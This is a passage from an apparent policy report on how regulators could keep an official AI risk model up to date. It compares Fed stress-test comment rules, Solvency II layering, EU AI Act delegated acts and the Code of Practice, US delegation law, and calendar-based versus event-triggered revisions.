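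Most of that reduction probably comes from averaging rather than from public comment. When a requirement is the mean of the last two results, each new result replaces an old one but counts for only half. If results vary independently from year to year, averaging alone halves the typical change. The Fed could have got the same benefit by averaging the results of secret models. Publication may still help banks anticipate changes.

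Finally, the banks say that the law requires all this, and an AI regulator should take that argument seriously even if it rejects the others. The more directly a model determines what a firm may do, the stronger the firm's claim that the model is a rule. If an official AI risk model determines whether a developer can release a system, the developer will ask to comment on the equations, and a court may well side with the developer. A regulator that skips comment to save four months could lose much more time if a judge strikes down the revision.

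Regulators could avoid the problem by making the model less binding. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using its stress test, which he considers increasingly hollow, to set capital requirements. According to 鲍, Appel would instead use the test as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. Agencies can usually revise such a tool without notice and comment because it imposes no obligations. An AI regulator could keep an exploratory model of this kind alongside its binding one, revise it monthly, and use it to check how outdated the binding one had become. The regulator would still need a legal way to act on what it found.

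### What the freeze shows

Barr had warned that public comment would make the stress tests stagnate, and in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026) he treats the Fed's February decision as proof. Within four months of his warning, the Fed had frozen banks' buffers at levels he called outdated. Normally, it would have used the 2026 test to set new ones.

Opening the models to comment made the evidence behind the buffers a year older. The existing buffers come from the 2025 test, which used balance sheets from the end of 2024. Those balance sheets will be two and a half years old when the 2027 results come out in June of that year. Without the freeze, the buffers in force by then would have been based on data from the end of 2025.

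But the new process did not force the Fed to keep the old requirements. The Fed had run its existing models and published the results. It could have used those results to set new buffers, as Barr wanted, and replaced the models later. The governors judged it worse to issue new requirements from models they might soon correct than to keep the old ones, and another board could have decided differently.

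The freeze also probably kept buffers higher, on the whole, than new ones would have been. A bank's buffer depends on how far its capital falls in the test, and in 2026 capital fell by the smallest amount since the 2020 reform. Barr would reply that this result was too mild, because the Fed had made several model changes that reduced the test's severity and left out others that would have kept it realistic. Even so, the episode is better evidence that public comment causes delay than that it weakens requirements.

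One transition also can't show how the process will work in an ordinary year. In 2025 the Fed published all 21 models for the first time, proposed changes to many of them, and rewrote its method for designing scenarios. In future it should have to defend only the changes it wants to make. The 2027 test will be the first trial of this process. Barr's prediction will look too gloomy if the Fed makes substantial improvements to its models that year and the next, but he will have been right if it starts to avoid any change large enough to need comment. The Fed could do that and still keep to its schedule.

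### Which changes have to wait

The Fed's definition of a material change determines how much of the models can be revised quickly. A change must qualify first by type and then by size. New data never count as a model change, even if re-estimating an equation with them alters every coefficient. Mechanical updates, such as a new tax rate, don't count either. Only a new model or a conceptual change to an old one, such as a different assumption or statistical technique, is then assessed for size.

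A conceptual change is material if it would move any one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points), or all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 10 basis points. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, 20 basis points is $2 billion of capital. The average ignores the direction of the changes. If three banks' ratios moved by +15, −12 and +6 basis points, the Fed would calculate an average of (15 + 12 + 6) ÷ 3 = 11, rather than 3, and would have to seek comment.

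The thresholds are fairly strict. Under its earlier policy, the Fed called a change highly material only when it moved a bank's ratio by 50 basis points. This time it chose 20 basis points because smaller changes, once halved by averaging, were unlikely to affect a bank's requirement. It said it would consider 10 if it did not adopt averaging as proposed.

A small conceptual change can go straight into the next test, and the public learns of it by 15 May. A large one may have to wait a year longer. Suppose the Fed discovers a serious flaw in March 2027. A comment round as quick as the one for the 2026 scenarios would end in June, after the deadline for the 2027 models. The correction would wait for the 2028 test, and its effect would first appear in results 15 months after the discovery. Under the old process, the Fed could have fixed the flaw within weeks.

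So the errors that matter most can take the longest to correct. This is hard to avoid, because larger changes also give firms a better reason to be heard. But it gives an agency an incentive to divide its work into small changes. The Federal Reserve proposed to judge each change separately. It could then make five changes that each raised one bank's ratio by 15 basis points, a total of 75, without taking comment on any of them, as long as the average effect of each across banks stayed below 10. It asked whether it should add the effects together instead. An AI regulator should add them, because developers would otherwise suspect it of splitting up changes to avoid scrutiny.

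A materiality test can also miss an important change if it uses old data. The Fed measures materiality with the previous year's scenario and data, which is usually harmless in banking. In AI, suppose the regulator adds a new pathway to its model for systems that can carry out whole attacks alone, and tests the change on last year's systems, none of which could. The estimated harm stays the same, so the change counts as immaterial and the regulator can adopt it at once. This year's systems then fail the limit because of an equation nobody had a chance to comment on. The regulator should measure materiality on the newest systems it has tested, and perhaps on a hypothetical stronger one.

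Applied to the toy model with its $20 million estimate, the Fed's approach gives these results, if the regulator treats a 10% change in estimated harm as material:

| Revision | New estimate | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A recount raises the number of criminal groups from 20 to 30 | $30 million | Immediate, because only the data change |
| A new factor for safeguards that stop 5% of attacks | $19 million | Immediate, because the effect is small |
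| A new factor for safeguards that stop half of attacks | $10 million | Comment first |
| A new pathway that adds $40 million of harm | $60 million | Comment first |

In the first row, the exemption for data lets a 50% increase take effect at once, while a 10% increase from a conceptual change would have to wait. Much of the drift in an official AI risk model would be in its parameters, so a regulator that secured this exemption could keep up with much of it.

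The banking analogy is harder to apply to the score mapping. The Fed's coefficients come from recorded losses, and anyone with the data and the method would get nearly the same numbers. An AI regulator would get its mapping from expert elicitation, where the answers depend on which experts it asks. A developer could reasonably argue that a new panel of experts is a new assumption rather than new data. To address this, the regulator could take public comment once on the procedure, including how it chooses experts, what it asks them and how it combines their answers. Each new round would then only fill in the numbers, much as the Fed fills in its scenarios in February.

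Exempting data from public comment would not help with new pathways, the last row of the table. While a new pathway is out for comment, the official estimate stays too low, and any open weights a developer releases in the meantime cannot be recalled. A bank with too little capital, by contrast, can usually raise more the following year. There is therefore a case for an AI regulator to set a lower threshold for public comment on changes that reduce estimated harm than on changes that increase it. This would also counteract Barr's ratchet, because revisions that favour developers would receive the most scrutiny. Developers would call it unfair, and they would have a point if the regulator's first estimates of new pathways often turned out to be too high.

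## What can be left to delegated acts and technical annexes?

The Fed keeps its models' coefficients out of its regulations, so it can re-estimate an equation without consulting anyone. OFHEO wrote its coefficients into a regulation and needed a new rule to change even one. An AI law would have to determine where each part of an official risk model belongs, and the usual approach is to divide the model into layers. A statute fixes the purpose and the duties. A second instrument, which an executive body can adopt without passing a new law, fixes the structure. A technical annex or published table holds the numbers that change most.

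The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, pass them. A law can allow the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which amend or supplement non-essential parts of the law and take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also allow implementing acts, which make sure everyone applies the law in the same way. A committee of national officials votes on these. An annex is part of the law itself, so the Commission can change it only where the law allows.

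### One insurance model with several clocks

The EU's insurance rules, known as Solvency II, have worked in layers since 2016. They include an official risk model, the standard formula, which calculates how much capital an insurer needs. (An insurer may use its own model instead if its supervisor approves.)

The top layer is a directive that Parliament and the Council passed in 2009. It requires enough capital to cover an insurer's losses over the coming year with 99.5% probability. A delegated regulation contains most of the equations. For shares listed in developed countries, for example, the insurer has to assume that prices fall by 39%, plus an adjustment in percentage points:

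adjustment = ½ × (percentage by which share prices exceed their three-year average − 8)

If prices are 20% above the average, the adjustment is 6 points and the assumed fall is 45%. If they are 4% below it, the adjustment is −6 points and the assumed fall is 33%. On €1 billion of shares, the assumed loss therefore drops from €450 million to €330 million with no change to the equation. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, publishes the adjustment every month, and the directive limits it to 10 points in either direction.

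EIOPA also publishes monthly tables of the interest rates that insurers use to value future payments. For payments more than about 20 years away, it moves the euro rates towards an assumed long-term rate. It recalculates that long-term rate once a year, and its own method limits each change to 0.15 percentage points, so the long-term rate for the euro took five years to fall from 4.2% to 3.45%.

The upper layers change more slowly. EIOPA finished its advice on the first general revision of the equations in February 2018, and the revision took effect in July 2019, about 16 months later. The Commission proposed changes to the directive in September 2021, and they will apply from January 2027.

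Monthly updates kept the interest rate tables accurate but did not fix what EIOPA considered an error in the formula that uses them. The formula tests insurers against a fall in interest rates, but it assumes that rates already below zero can't fall further. Euro rates then spent years below zero and did fall further. EIOPA recommended a correction in 2018, but the Commission left it to a wider review, and insurers will start to apply it in 2027.

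Legislators can put a number in the law itself and still let another body change it. An annex to the directive lists how strongly different kinds of loss tend to occur together, such as a correlation of 0.25 between market losses and life insurance losses. Parliament and the Council passed that figure as part of the directive, but the directive lets the Commission replace it by delegated act if necessary.

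### What the AI Act lets the Commission change

The EU's AI Act contains a threshold that goes out of date, though it contains no official risk model. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but a developer can try to rebut the presumption.

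Under *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can therefore change the 10^25 threshold and add capability tests. It is less clear that it could stop using computation as the measure, because amending a threshold is different from replacing the quantity it applies to.

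The Commission can also designate a single model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act gives the criteria. As Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, sets them out in its marked-up text of the amended Act, they are:

- the number of parameters in the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
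- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex lists criteria without weights or an equation, so two officials could apply them to the same model and disagree. The Commission can also update these criteria by delegated act.

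Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission has to consult experts from every member state. *Article 97*, as published by the European Commission, then gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, which either can extend to six. The wait ends early if both say they won't object. They can reject the act but not rewrite it. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the power at any time, although acts already in force remain valid.

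If AI capability doubles every four months and e = 1, the objection period alone leaves a new parameter too low by a factor of 1.7, or 2.8 if Parliament or the Council asks for the extension. That delay is acceptable for changes to a model's structure, but too long for numbers that need monthly or quarterly updates.

These powers decide which developers have duties. They don't allow the Commission to calculate expected harm or to set a limit on it.

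### A power that nobody has used

The Commission has had the power to adopt delegated acts on the threshold and Annex XIII since August 2024 but appears not to have used it. In February 2026 it ranked its work on the Act in an internal document. A review of the compute threshold was among the priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), while the criteria for designating models were among the tasks it put aside (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). Two months later, experts and national governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The objection period has never started, so nobody knows how long a complete revision would take.

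Part of the difficulty is that people who call the threshold outdated want different things. Dozens of models will soon exceed 10^25 operations, many of them far from the most advanced. Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA wanted the Commission to raise the number. But developers also keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, by December 2026, three years after negotiators settled on 10^25, a developer could reach the same capability with about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 23 times less computation.

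The threshold should go up if the aim is to cover only the leading models, and down if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of ability. The Act is closer to the first aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model that could help with a biological attack in 2024 did not become safer when better models appeared. An official AI risk model would therefore need to follow the second aim and use a fixed scale of harm.

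The legal wording also puts little time pressure on the Commission, because it says "when necessary" rather than giving a date. LexisNexis notes that the Commission can decide when to act if the basic law sets no deadline. By contrast, the 2026 amendment created a new delegated power over overlapping product safety rules and, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, required the Commission to use it by 2 August 2027. Courts can enforce a deadline like this. After the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission still didn't adopt the criteria until 2017.

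### Five years of legislation

Passing the Act took much longer than a delegated act should. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, since ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022, so lawmakers had to add one during negotiations. The duties for developers of these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

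The 2026 amendment was faster:

| Step | AI Act | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote on the agreed text | March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Total | 39 months | 8 months |

The amendment's dates come from the European Commission's proposal *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the text adopted by the European Parliament (2026), Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* (2026), and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

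Eight months is quick for a law, but at e = 1 a parameter would still be about four times too low by the end of that time. The lawmakers were also hurrying to meet an unusual deadline, which a regulator can't count on having whenever its risk model needs new equations. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The amendment postponing the rules came six days before they were due to apply.

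The amendment also left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The Commission could have changed it without Parliament and the Council, but did not do so in the period when they rewrote large parts of the Act. The OFHEO case likewise shows that a regulator may not use its legal power to make revisions.

### What the Code of Practice can and can't do

Most of the detail on how developers should assess risk is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it with the help of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The call for "state of the art" risk modelling is in the Code's safety and security chapter, and the other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

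The Code can change without legislation. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the Code, and neither Parliament nor the Council can veto changes. A new edition could require developers to use particular scenarios, report results at several token budgets or compare their estimates with a baseline that the AI Office publishes. That would bring the EU close to an official risk model.

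But a code can be slow to write. The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and the final text came out after three drafts on 10 July 2025, two months late. The process took 345 days, about as long as the Fed's reform of its stress tests. Later editions should take less time if they change only one chapter.

The Commission can also refine the Code by explaining it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk, and turns it into a checklist. A similar report could explain what state-of-the-art risk modelling requires this year. Developers would have good reason to follow it, but they could still argue in court that the Code means something else.

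The Code's main weakness is that it's voluntary. Developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this to the Commission by other adequate means. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most relevant developers have signed. But Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Code also can't add duties that the Act doesn't contain or change who has to comply. If a new edition adopted a strict official estimate of harm, the developers with the worst results would have the most reason to leave.

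Signing doesn't guarantee that a developer is within the law either. Only a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. Standards are also slow to produce. The Commission requested a set for high-risk systems in May 2023, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

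One provision of the Act comes closest in current EU law to a legal basis for an official AI risk model. If nobody had finished an adequate code by August 2025, the Commission could have used an implementing act to set "common rules" for assessing systemic risk, which would have been binding on every developer. The Commission accepted the Code, so the power is dormant, and lawyers could dispute whether a later finding that the Code had become inadequate would revive it.

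### Who can redefine "frontier model" in the US?

US federal law has no equivalent, because no federal statute defines the most advanced models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closest. It set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. An executive order can delegate a definition quickly, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025.

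California, New York and Illinois have since written a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations into their statutes. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department must consider scientific developments, standards elsewhere, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. The legislature must pass a new law to change the definitions. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, contrasts this with the Commission's power to amend its threshold directly, and proposes that Congress have CAISI write and regularly update a federal definition based on capability.

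California had considered a stronger version in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have let a state agency set the computation threshold from 2027. It would also have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a figure that only the legislature could have changed. As the price of computation fell, that fixed figure would have excluded more and more models, however carefully the agency updated the computation threshold.

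*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written in late 2024, describes a federal precedent from the 1990s, when the US restricted exports of supercomputers, defined as computers above a set number of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the government had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became meaningless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The power to change the limit was not enough, because officials also needed to change the measure.

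An agency's power to define technical terms depends on how clearly Congress grants it. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2010, the Energy Department decided that "small electric motors" included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that the limit should be one horsepower, but a court accepted the department's definition because the statute was unclear. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a judge would now decide which definition fits the statute best.

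A further obstacle is the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. The agency defines frontier models by computation for ten years, then switches to a capability test because someone has found a cheap way to train dangerous systems. A sceptical court could decide that Congress never clearly authorised the switch. Congress could reduce this risk by stating in the law that the agency may change the measure as well as the numerical threshold, and may use capability tests or estimates of harm.

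### Guidance and other people's standards

A US agency that lacks such a power can still issue guidance, which explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. Guidance does not need notice and comment, and the agency can replace it quickly, but guidance can't create a legal duty. In 2000 a federal appeals court threw out an environmental guidance document because the agency was treating it as binding on companies and state officials.

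An AI regulator could publish a new mapping from scores to expected harm every month as guidance, and use it to choose which systems to investigate. But it couldn't block a release merely because the expected harm under that guidance exceeded $25 million; it would have to prove from the evidence in each case that the system broke the law.

A regulator might also want to adopt an outside body's test, such as a hacking benchmark that a research group regularly updates. US federal regulations can incorporate an outside standard by reference, but only in a specified edition. When the outside body issues a new edition, the old one remains law until the agency amends its rule. Some US workplace safety rules still refer to editions from the 1960s.

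A rule that automatically adopts each new version of a private group's standard also raises a constitutional concern, because the group could then change the law without any official's approval. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers, together with miners, set wages and hours for their competitors. State courts have often objected to laws that adopt future changes to private standards. SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, without requiring any particular one.

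A regulator can rely on outside work if it keeps the final decision. US telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund for rural and low-income customers. Congress set the fund's purposes, the Federal Communications Commission wrote the method, and a private administrator estimates the costs every quarter. The commission publishes the resulting percentage, which takes effect unless the commission intervenes within 14 days. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three, finding that Congress had given enough direction and that the commission remained in control. An AI regulator could adopt new test versions in much the same way.

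### The limits of delegation

That ruling also shows that the traditional limit on delegation in the US is still loose. Congress has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, under which Congress would make the important policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. Under that test, a statute that set a limit on expected harm and listed the evidence to use would be much less vulnerable than one that told a regulator to "keep AI risk acceptable."

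The EU's treaties limit delegation by reserving the essential elements of a subject for legislation. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice applied this principle when it annulled rules on patrolling sea borders because they gave border guards powers to stop and search ships. Granting such powers required political choices that belonged to the legislature.

The boundary is harder to draw when setting a number is also a political choice. EU law limited nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. In 2016, when regulators began testing cars on real roads, the Commission let new models emit 2.1 times the limit at first (168 milligrams) and 1.5 times later (120 milligrams). It cited measurement uncertainty and the industry's need for time. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the General Court agreed that the Commission had in effect changed the limit, which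 only the legislature could do. The Court of Justice overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it remains unsettled whether the Commission had the power to grant the allowance.

Setting a safety margin in an AI risk model is partly a decision about how much risk to accept. If a regulator doubles a $20 million estimate to allow for future growth, the system fails a $25 million limit. If the regulator halves a $40 million estimate because the test is noisy, the system passes. Either decision may be reasonable.

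Courts may also examine whether a technical test measures what the law intended. In 2018 the General Court annulled the EU's energy labelling rules for vacuum cleaners after the manufacturer Dyson challenged them. The directive called for information about energy consumption during use, but the Commission's test used machines with empty dust containers. If an AI law required estimates of real-world harm, a test that used far fewer tokens than criminals do could face a similar challenge.

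### Sorting the toy model into layers

These cases suggest a division of the four-factor example:

| Part of the model | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The $25 million limit, and expected yearly harm as the measure | Statute | It decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Developers' duty to provide systems for testing | Statute | It creates an obligation |
| Groups × attempts × chance of success × damage | Delegated act or regulation | Evidence can change it, but it affects every developer |
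| A new pathway, or a new factor for safeguards | Delegated act or regulation | It changes what the other numbers mean |
| The method for choosing experts and combining their estimates | Delegated act or regulation | It determines the score mapping |
| The rule for safety margins | Delegated act or regulation | It is partly a choice about risk |
| 20 groups, 50 attempts and $500,000 of damage | Published table | New data can change them at any time |
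| The percentages in the score mapping | Published table | They go out of date fastest |
| Test version, token budget and scaffold | Published table | The score means little without them |

The statute should limit expected harm and leave the choice of tests to delegated acts or technical annexes. A statutory limit of 50% on a particular hacking benchmark would become meaningless once every new system exceeded it, as happened with the supercomputer limit. A limit on expected harm still makes sense when the tests change. Lawmakers may not want to choose a figure such as $25 million, because it implies that they tolerate some harm. But the 99.5% confidence level in Solvency II shows that a legislature can set such a figure. If lawmakers refuse, the next best place for the figure is a delegated act, because Parliament and the Council can at least reject it.

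The score mapping is the hardest part to place. If the regulator raises the chance of success at a score of 40% from 4% to 6%, a system previously estimated at $20 million goes above the $25 million limit. A developer could fairly say that a change with this effect is too important to make in a table. But moving the mapping up a layer could leave it far out of date. If changes took 16 months, like the first revision of Solvency II's equations, each new mapping would start out too low by a factor of 16 at e = 1, or four at e = 0.5. With a one-month lag and monthly tables, it would never be too low by more than a factor of 1.4 at e = 1.

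The compromise suggested earlier for public comment would work here too. The delegated act would set out the method, and the table would contain only the results. The regulator could not then choose a convenient percentage, and a developer could challenge a number by showing that the regulator had not followed the method. The regulator should also publish how each new table changes the estimates for systems near the limit, so that lawmakers can see when a technical update has large consequences.

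Lawmakers might also want to cap how far a table's values can move, as Solvency II does for share prices and long-term interest rates. Those caps suit numbers that tend to return to an average or change slowly, but in AI they could recreate the delay the table was meant to avoid. If the chance of success could rise by at most 25% a quarter while the true value doubled every four months, the true value would be 3.3 times the official one after a year, even with four punctual updates. If lawmakers insist on a cap, it would be safer to limit only reductions in estimated harm, because a parameter that falls too slowly makes the estimate too cautious.

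## When should a revision follow the calendar, an event or an emergency?

A regulator can revise its risk model on fixed dates or when an event casts doubt on the model. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where experts reached no consensus on how often to update an AI risk model, but generally agreed that changes in the evidence should prompt updates and that a fixed schedule alone isn't enough. With only a schedule, the model can fall behind when AI advances quickly, and modellers can waste effort re-validating it when little has changed.

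Jackson and colleagues give four examples of events that could trigger an update: the release of a much more capable AI model, evidence of a new kind of attack campaign, a new evaluation result, and the failure of one of the risk model's core assumptions. None is yet precise enough to oblige a regulator to act.

### Making the triggers precise

If the arrival of a much more capable AI model is to trigger a review, the regulator has to decide what "much more capable" means. Suppose it starts a review whenever the best system's time horizon has doubled. At the recent pace, that happens about every four months, so while the pace holds, the trigger works much like a calendar. If the doubling time falls to two months, reviews come twice as often without anyone having to amend a schedule. A single measurement is too noisy, however, so the regulator should look for the same jump on several tests.

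Waiting for a release also delays the revision, because the regulator still has to test the system and consult experts. It could start earlier by using developers' forecasts. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

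A new kind of attack can reveal a pathway that the risk model leaves out. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. That casts doubt on the toy model's assumption that people's working time limits the number of attacks. Anthropic had detected the campaign two months before it told the public, and a regulator would need to know sooner. Under the EU code, a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to tell the AI Office, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. But developers don't see most private use of open-weight models, so they can't report incidents that arise from it. Jackson and colleagues add that public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether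 AI played a part.

An evaluation result, such as AISI's finding about larger token budgets on hacking tasks, can change the estimate even when nobody has released anything. The regulator has to say whose results can trigger a review, because if any published study could force one, a developer could take up the regulator's staff time by publishing weak studies about a rival.

### A log of assumptions

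The failure of an assumption is the hardest of the four events to notice, because modellers often make an assumption while building the model and never return to it. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumption behind every parameter, together with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. When new information arrives, staff can then see which parameters it affects. An entry for the toy model might read as follows, with invented evidence:

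| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter | 50 attempts per group per year |
| Assumption | People do most of the work in an attack, so their time limits the number of attempts |
| Evidence | Police files on 12 groups, 2023 to 2025 |
| Confidence | Medium; plausible range 30 to 90 |
| Effect on the estimate | Proportional: 100 attempts would double the harm |
| Sources to watch | Incident reports, threat intelligence, developers' usage logs |
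| Update trigger | More than 62 attempts per group, or two documented campaigns in which agents worked mostly alone |
| Next check | Monthly, by the cybercrime team |

The last four rows go beyond what the workshop proposed, so that the log can be used to start reviews as well as keep a record. The number 62 comes from the $25 million limit. For a system that scores 40%, the estimated harm would reach that limit at 62.5 attempts per group, so a rise beyond that point could change a decision. The second half of the trigger concerns the structure of the equation. If agents work mostly alone, the equation itself is wrong, so a new count of attempts won't be enough.

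A full model could have hundreds of entries, and workshop participants worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation are already short of resources. Sensitivity analysis can help set priorities. If varying an entry across its plausible range barely changes the final estimate, staff can check that entry rarely.

The log also needs information from developers, who hold the usage records that show how criminals use their systems, and from intelligence agencies, which hold much of the rest. Jackson and colleagues point out that monitoring depends on who can see this information and who has the mandate and resources to act on it.

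### The calendars in EU law

EU rules already contain several review schedules. The European Commission's *Article 112* gives those in the AI Act, and its *General FAQ* gives the review period for the Code of Practice.

| What somebody has to review | Who reviews it | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Commission | 1 year |
| The AI Act as a whole | Commission | First report by August 2029, then every 4 years |
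| The Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 years |
| A developer's safety framework | Developer that signed the Code | 12 months |
| The risk report on a developer's most capable models | Developer that signed the Code | 6 months, with exceptions |

The European Commission's first yearly review of the AI Act shows how little a deadline can achieve. The Commission adopted its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force in August 2024. Officials had examined 3,791 reported AI incidents, but none after May 2025, so the newest incident data was almost a year old. Most national governments that responded thought it too early to change the Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, since many of the rules did not apply yet.

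The report did note one potential gap, concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council had agreed 13 days earlier to amend the Act. The amended Act bans such systems, so lawmakers had responded to the problem before the procedure meant to alert them to it had done so.

The yearly review also doesn't cover the 10^25 threshold, which has no review date of its own.

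Developers that sign the Code have stricter duties. They must update a model's risk report whenever they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for its safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues list examples that match the ways a score mapping goes out of date, including new tools, more inference compute, and developments that undermine the tests. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which sets no clear deadline.

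A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The first exception is risky on its own, because criminals can learn to do more with an unchanged model. The general duty to update should cover that case, but only if the developer notices what criminals have learned to do.

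Developers therefore have to revisit their assessments about four times as often as the AI Office has to revisit the Code. The Code's slower schedule is tolerable while it contains mostly procedures. If it also contained a score mapping, after two years without revision the mapping would be 64 times too low at e = 1, or eight times too low at e = 0.5.

### An industry that tried triggers and gave them up

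The best evidence on the choice between calendars and triggers comes from derivatives, contracts whose value depends on things such as interest rates. When two firms trade derivatives without a clearing house between them, rules often require each to provide collateral in case it defaults. Most firms calculate the amount with a model from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), an industry body. The model combines each contract's sensitivity to market prices with risk weights, which represent how far those prices might move. ISDA sets the weights, so this isn't an official risk model, but regulators supervise its use. EU firms now have to apply for permission to use it, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA SIMM EU Regulatory Approval Requirements* (2025).

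ISDA originally recalibrated the model once a year. *ISDA SIMM to Move to Semiannual Calibration* (O'Malia, 2023) describes how ISDA added a route for revisions between the yearly ones after interest rates became volatile in late 2022. Every quarter, ISDA checked whether markets had gone through a new period of stress and whether low risk weights had left a material, systemic shortage of collateral. If both were true, it recalibrated the main weights for the affected type of risk, and the new version took effect six to eight months later.

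ISDA used the new route once, in 2023, and then replaced it. ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia, called off-cycle updates "complex and unpredictable". According to *Why Isda ditched ‘off-cycle’ updates for Simm*, they annoyed the industry, while regulators wanted recalibrations that were more frequent but also more predictable. Since 2025 ISDA has revised the model twice a year, regardless of market conditions. A review of every parameter takes effect in July and a review of the main risk weights in December (ISDA, 2025). The version that took effect on 6 December 2025 used data up to the end of June, a revision lag of just over five months.

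The trigger saved disappointingly little time because nearly all of the delay came after it. If a shock comes at a random time, the next quarterly check is on average a month and a half away, and the procedure then takes six to eight months, for a total of 7.5 to 9.5 months. With two revisions a year, the next data cut-off is on average three months away, and a five-month lag brings the total to eight months.

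So ISDA's experience shows that triggers need a fast procedure behind them, not that they are useless. Waiting is also more dangerous with AI than with markets, because interest rates that have jumped often settle down again before the next revision, whereas AI capability has so far kept rising.

### Neglect and dispute

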